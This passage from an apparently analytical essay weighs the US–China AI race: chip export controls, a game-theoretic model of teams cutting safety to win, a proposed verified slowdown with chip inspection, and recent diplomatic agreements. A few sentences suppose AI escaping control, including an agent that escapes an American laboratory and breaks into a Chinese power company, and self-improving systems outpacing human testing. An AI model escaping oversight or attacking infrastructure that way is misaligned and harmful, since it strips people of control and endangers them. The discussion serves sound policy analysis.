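China's rules apply to services for the public and mostly govern what chatbots may say, so a laboratory can keep training new models while it waits for approval. The rules are not evidence that China restrains development. Followers also have an easier task than leaders because they can copy. China's experience therefore fits the calculation for the 30-day review, in which delaying a release sets a country back far less than halting research. Sacks could also fairly say that China's content rules do nothing to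 offset an American limit on research, such as the one in SB 27.

### Chips matter more than paperwork

American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and they probably affect the race far more than any safety law now in force. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington also let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips, the United States would add only about twice as much.

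By Alexander's conversion, a fall from 10 times to 2 times amounts to a loss of 8 to 17 months, about 80 times the effect of a 2 per cent rise in training costs. The projections cover new chips rather than all the chips in use, so the loss would build up gradually, but the difference is too large for that to change the comparison.

Enforcement of the chip controls is weak. Alexander reports that the agency responsible has about $50 million a year to spend on them. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios of the White House claimed that Moonshot had violated the controls by using Nvidia chips to develop Kimi K3. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the claim by the end of the month, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

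Alexander accuses Sacks and others of inconsistency because they cite the race with China to oppose small safety rules, but favour selling chips to China. Their position could be consistent, because Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to buy from Chinese manufacturers, which might keep China dependent on American technology. Alexander replies that China is determined to make its own chips either way, and would use American ones until it could. Krishnan, who disagrees with Alexander about safety rules, also thinks export controls on chips are probably good, even though they help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei.

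Abiri is more sceptical of the controls. He points out that DeepSeek reportedly spent $6 million training its January 2025 model on export-restricted chips, though he notes the overall development cost was probably much higher. He also cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that export controls had harmed innovation. But that study covers research at chip companies, not what Chinese AI laboratories could do with more chips. Krishnan reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, has called access to chips his biggest barrier. The controls have evidently not stopped China, but Liang's complaint suggests that they have slowed it down.

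### Would deregulation buy a lasting lead?

Abiri argues that deregulation makes sense as a strategy only if rules cause serious delay, a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, and being first adds more to a country's security than rushing takes away. He thinks all three conditions are false. The second matters here because even a rule that caused serious delay would do little strategic harm if the lost time would not have produced a lasting lead.

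He argues that knowledge about AI spreads too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Laboratories publish models that others can download, researchers change jobs, and hackers steal secrets. Imitation also gets cheaper. Training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though the United States had about ten times as much computing infrastructure and far more private investment.

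Tests like MMLU exaggerate how completely the gap closed. The best models already answered most MMLU questions correctly, so the test could no longer distinguish well between them. The harder hacking tests of July 2026 still showed a wide gap. Yet Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5 within about four months of Mythos 5's release. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. American companies seem able to stay roughly half a year ahead, but not to extend that lead to two years.

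This supports Abiri against anyone who hopes to deregulate now, build a lead that rivals can't close, and deal with safety later. It is a weaker argument against someone who values even a short lead. A country that is always six months ahead can find the flaws in its own software before its rivals do, as Anthropic's Mythos showed in April 2026. On this view, the country has to keep renewing its lead, and a rule that shortens the lead does harm every year.

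Both sides can point to how short the lead is. Sacks can say that a 30-day review would use up a large part of a six-month lead. Abiri can answer that skipping the review gains only 30 days, after which the rival reaches the same point anyway. How much those days matter depends on how AI develops. Krishnan thinks that if it progresses gradually, the loser of the race ends up like Europe, which he considers bearable. If AI rapidly improves itself and the first country to build a superintelligence keeps its advantage permanently, even a one-month delay matters.

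METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, which suggests the world has moved slightly closer to the second case. At that pace, a rule that halts development for 30 days prevents as much progress as a 60-day halt once did.

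## Does an AI race count for or against strict rules?

An AI race may be a reason for strict rules as well as against them. The United States probably leads China by about half a year, so a rule that halted American AI research for several months could use up most of that lead. Many people consider this a decisive objection to such a rule. But the pressure to stay ahead also tempts developers to skip precautions, which strict rules could require.

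### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this temptation with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.

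After that, only the winner's safety level matters. If the winner chose a level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to a losing team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

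The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows any team's ability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But disaster also becomes more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and this loss equals the same tiny amount times 1/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If that formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

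With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 60 per cent, although no team wants one. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for this and other cases, all with a μ of 2.

| Probability of disaster | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
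|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely in this model. More surprisingly, so does knowing how capable the other teams are. When every team knows everyone's ability, the leader cuts its safety until the runner-up no longer finds it worth competing, and its safety level ends up equal to its lead divided by the enmity, e. A leader 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.3. This is discouraging for a real race in which the leader is a few months ahead and anyone can look up the latest test scores.

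However, extra teams can reduce the danger if ability matters much more than cutting corners on safety and each team knows only its own ability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Suppose a safety law requires only one of the model's five bitter rivals to be completely safe, and the other four stay at a safety level of 0.4. The regulated team's chance of winning falls from 20 per cent to about 3, while the probability of disaster falls only from 60 per cent to 58. If the law binds all five teams, each still has a 20 per cent chance of winning, and the probability of disaster falls to zero.

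No real law could make AI completely safe, and real precautions don't always slow a developer down. The model also assumes that one team wins outright. But it explains why a rule can be nearly useless if it binds only one competitor and excellent if it binds all of them. It also suggests that national laws can do some good without a treaty, because several of the leading competitors are American companies and one American law could bind them all.

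### Two countries, two games

Whether governments race depends on what they think they are racing towards. Suppose the United States and China can each race or hold back. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the value of the outcome to the United States and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented.

In the first table, winning is safe and losing is terrible.

| | China holds back | China races |
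|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 12, 12 | 0, 20 |
| **US races** | 20, 0 | 8, 8 |

The United States does better by racing whatever China does, because it gets 20 rather than 12 if China holds back, and 8 rather than 0 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and get 8, though both would have preferred 12. Only a penalty for racing would solve this; trust would not, because each side would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

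Now suppose that if either country races, there is a one-in-four chance that an uncontrolled AI system harms both, which is worth −40 to each. A country that races alone has a three-quarters chance of getting 20 and a one-quarter chance of getting −40, which averages 5.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 12, 12 | −10, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, −10 | −4, −4 |

If the United States is sure that China will hold back, it should now hold back too, because that gives it 12 rather than 5. If it expects China to race, it should race too, because −4 is better than −10. Holding back is the better choice if the United States thinks there is at least a 46 per cent chance that China will do the same. Restraint now depends on trust, which reliable evidence of what the other side is doing could create.

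Two officials with the same values can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about the probability of disaster. With these payoffs, racing against a restrained rival stops being worthwhile once that probability exceeds about 13 per cent. If a disaster is worth −200 instead of −40, which is not excessive for human extinction, the threshold falls below 4 per cent. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said the risks of moving too slowly are greater than those of imperfect alignment. His view makes sense if the first table is right, but not if the second is.

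The second table assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer made both sides more careless and raised the probability of disaster from 25 per cent to above 37.5 per cent, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did. Strict national rules would then be worthwhile even without an agreement.

### Is there a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson, two American law professors, think the word "race" is a mistake. The space race ended with the Moon landing, but military AI has no such finish line. A country that gets ahead has to stay ahead. It could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. They argue that governments should say so if they plan to do any of these things.

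They go further than Abiri on how fast knowledge spreads, and argue that when a leader speeds up, it can even help its rivals catch up. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers by reasoning for longer before it replied. The company revealed little about its methods, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a similar model four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's answers. Anthropic has described such campaigns by three Chinese companies, involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

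Arbel and Tokson point out that a few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. This suggests that America's lead in chips is more durable than its lead in models. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but think governments should weigh it against safety, as they do with medicines and cars.

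Even a short lead is useful for cybersecurity. But if the race has no finish line, neither the 20 nor the 0 in the first table would last long, which weakens the case for taking a large risk to get the 20.

Klaassen and McDonald (2026) raise a different objection in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*. They argue that governments are focusing on the wrong part of the race, because wide use of AI matters more than having the best model. Scott Alexander thinks wide use is the part China hopes to win. According to the paper, China has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and 18 fully automated port terminals. In a 2025 survey, 72 per cent of people in China said they trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. Klaassen and McDonald conclude that outside testing and worker protection would build trust and so help the West catch up.

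But better testing may not produce that trust. Klaassen and McDonald themselves attribute much of China's confidence to decades in which technology visibly improved people's lives. Their argument is more useful for deciding what to regulate. An automated port doesn't need superintelligence, so a country that believes wide use of AI matters most would lose little by accepting strict limits on the most powerful models.

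The United States has more to lose from such limits than China. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and the race to AGI. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in one year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend about $53 billion over three years.

### Could a short lead become decisive?

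The best reply to Arbel and Tokson is that AI may soon improve itself and so turn a short lead into a very large advantage. They doubt this because returns in technology usually diminish, and because chips, factories and electricity would still limit progress. Unless self-improvement brought exponential gains, they expect that a rival would catch up soon after its own systems began to improve themselves.

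But a lead of the same length can matter more if AI improves faster. Suppose two countries' AI systems improve at the same rate and one country is always six months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable. A constant time lag is therefore not reassuring by itself, though nobody knows whether capability could double every month or what a 64-fold advantage would allow a country to do.

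Even a huge advantage might not be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Arbel and Tokson note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by hacking. But the belief that the first country to build AGI wins everything could start a war even if it is false. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that a government might attack a rival's data centres if it believed the rival was close to AGI. Beijing might also act against Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, for the same reason.

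Rapid self-improvement would also make it harder to keep control. If AI improved so fast that a one-month lead was decisive, people would have very little time to test each new system before it built the next. The winner would therefore be especially likely to lose control of its AI in the same situation where winning is worth most. Anyone who argues for racing because there might be an intelligence explosion needs to explain why the first table would still apply.

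### The proposal for a verified slowdown

In July 2026 the forecasters at AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan for the United States and China to slow down together. Also called Plan A, it is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the two countries' action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that the group wants a "verified slowdown", in which several companies in several countries approach superintelligence gradually instead of racing in secret.

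Alexander, who helped write the plan, explains it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides could inspect. Companies would continue to train and sell AI there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

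The plan sets a rough time limit partly because treaties tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it in 2023. Another reason is that better chips and algorithms would eventually make dangerous AI so cheap to train that nobody could monitor everyone able to train it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research until development could proceed safely.

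### What could inspectors check?

Inspectors would have to confirm that each country used its declared computing power as it claimed, and that it had no large undeclared supply.

| What they would check | How they could do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers' and customers' records, counts by inspectors, devices on the chip that report its location | Chips that somebody has smuggled or sold off the books |
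| Data centres | Satellite images, electricity use, visits, security cameras | Small or disguised sites, and military sites that a government won't open |
| Large training runs | Monitoring equipment inside declared data centres, checks that a model came from the training its developer reported | Equipment not yet ready, and the risk of exposing secrets |

Chips are the best place to start because so few companies can make them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Alexander says equipment to monitor what the chips are doing would take another one to two years. He recently recommended grants to organisations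 building it, so he is not a neutral source.

AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If a country hid the other 1.5 per cent of its chips, a training run that would have taken all its chips 100 days would take the hidden ones about 18 years. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, then four years later the hidden chips could finish that run in under three months. An agreement that limited only chips would therefore weaken quickly, which is a good reason to restrict some research too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights". This openness would help outsiders check the companies' work, but it could give a secret project better algorithms.

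Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, doubts that inspection can work and concludes that even a bedroom could be used as an AI laboratory. Inspectors can find nuclear programmes because uranium plants are large and bomb tests shake the ground, but AI training gives inspectors no such signs. From outside, a training run on rented computers looks like weather forecasting. The finished model is a file that anyone can copy in seconds.

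He is right that satellites can't show what a data centre is computing, so inspectors would need access to the inside. But the bedroom is a poor example for frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports that the largest successful training run spread across different places reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that used advanced chips. Training a frontier model on ordinary phones and computers would take an estimated 5 to 10 per cent of all those in the world. Inspectors could hope to detect a new frontier training run, but they could do much less about a stolen copy of a model that already exists.

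*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) identifies two other problems that inspection has to overcome. Proving that something doesn't exist is much harder than proving that it does, so a country without a secret data centre may struggle to convince its rival. And the more a country reveals to inspectors, the more it may expose its secrets. In the racing model, knowing exactly how close a rival is makes each team less careful, so this information is useful while an agreement holds but dangerous if it collapses.

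### Would both sides want a deal?

Koonin's argument about self-interest is harder to answer. Countries tend to break agreements once keeping them becomes a burden, and the temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more useful in war. He argues that democracies would comply in public view, while closed states could treat compliance as optional. People who benefit from AI, such as doctors and farmers, would also press their governments to abandon the limits. He would instead pursue narrow agreements on fully autonomous lethal weapons, AI-assisted design of biological and chemical weapons, and attacks on the systems that control nuclear forces.

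Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson reaches the opposite conclusion in another Hoover paper. Ferguson thinks the race is dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to US-China détente built on AI arms control.

The payoff tables also leave out bargaining, because they give both countries 12 for holding back. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by giving its companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington might never accept. If a deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to keep China down. In the second table, even an unequal deal, worth 8 to one country and 16 to the other, is better for both than racing alone or together. But each country would want the 16, and they could spend years arguing about it.

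A reply to the *AI 2040* plan, also titled *AI 2040*, calls the plan only half a deal. The plan says a lot about how governments would see each other's computing power but, according to the reply, includes no procedures for making decisions. The two governments would need such procedures because they might disagree about when to raise the limit on capability.

*Additional research for Plan A* describes another objection, from the researcher Tom Davidson. During the slowdown, the world would accumulate a great deal of computing power that companies could not use to speed up AI. Davidson calls this "dry tinder" because, if the agreement collapsed, companies could use all of it at once to race faster. Limiting computing power instead of research would reduce this danger and might be easier to enforce, but it would leave less computing power for medicine and business.

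### What have governments agreed?

The United States and China have discussed AI since before the alarm of 2026, without much result. At their first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached, and adds that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of American president. Plan A would eventually conflict with the Lima understanding, because its scenario gives AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons around 2040.

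After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that they left unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The US published the dialogue's name as the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China published it as the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

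The channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might take it for an American attack. American officials could quickly call them to explain the accident and help stop the agent. Both governments could accept the channel, probably because it wouldn't slow anybody's research.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

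According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. A general who spends ten minutes approving 200 targets suggested by a computer is, in some sense, involved in all 200 decisions. The agreement also covers only military action, so it would not restrain a company building a superintelligence. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead.

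The US and Chinese governments are far from a verified AI slowdown, which would require them to manage the chip supply jointly. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the United States start more modestly, by using the dialogue to develop guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and prepare ways to verify compliance. This would not commit either side to a slowdown, but they could begin one sooner if they later wanted to.

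On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a better forum for this than a group of Western allies because it includes the United States and China.

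Xi's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that China could accept the principle that humans should control AI, while Trump's make it doubtful that the United States would accept new rules. A government gives up almost nothing by agreeing to that principle. It would find independent checks much harder to accept, especially if they meant letting foreign inspectors into the data centres where its companies train their best models.
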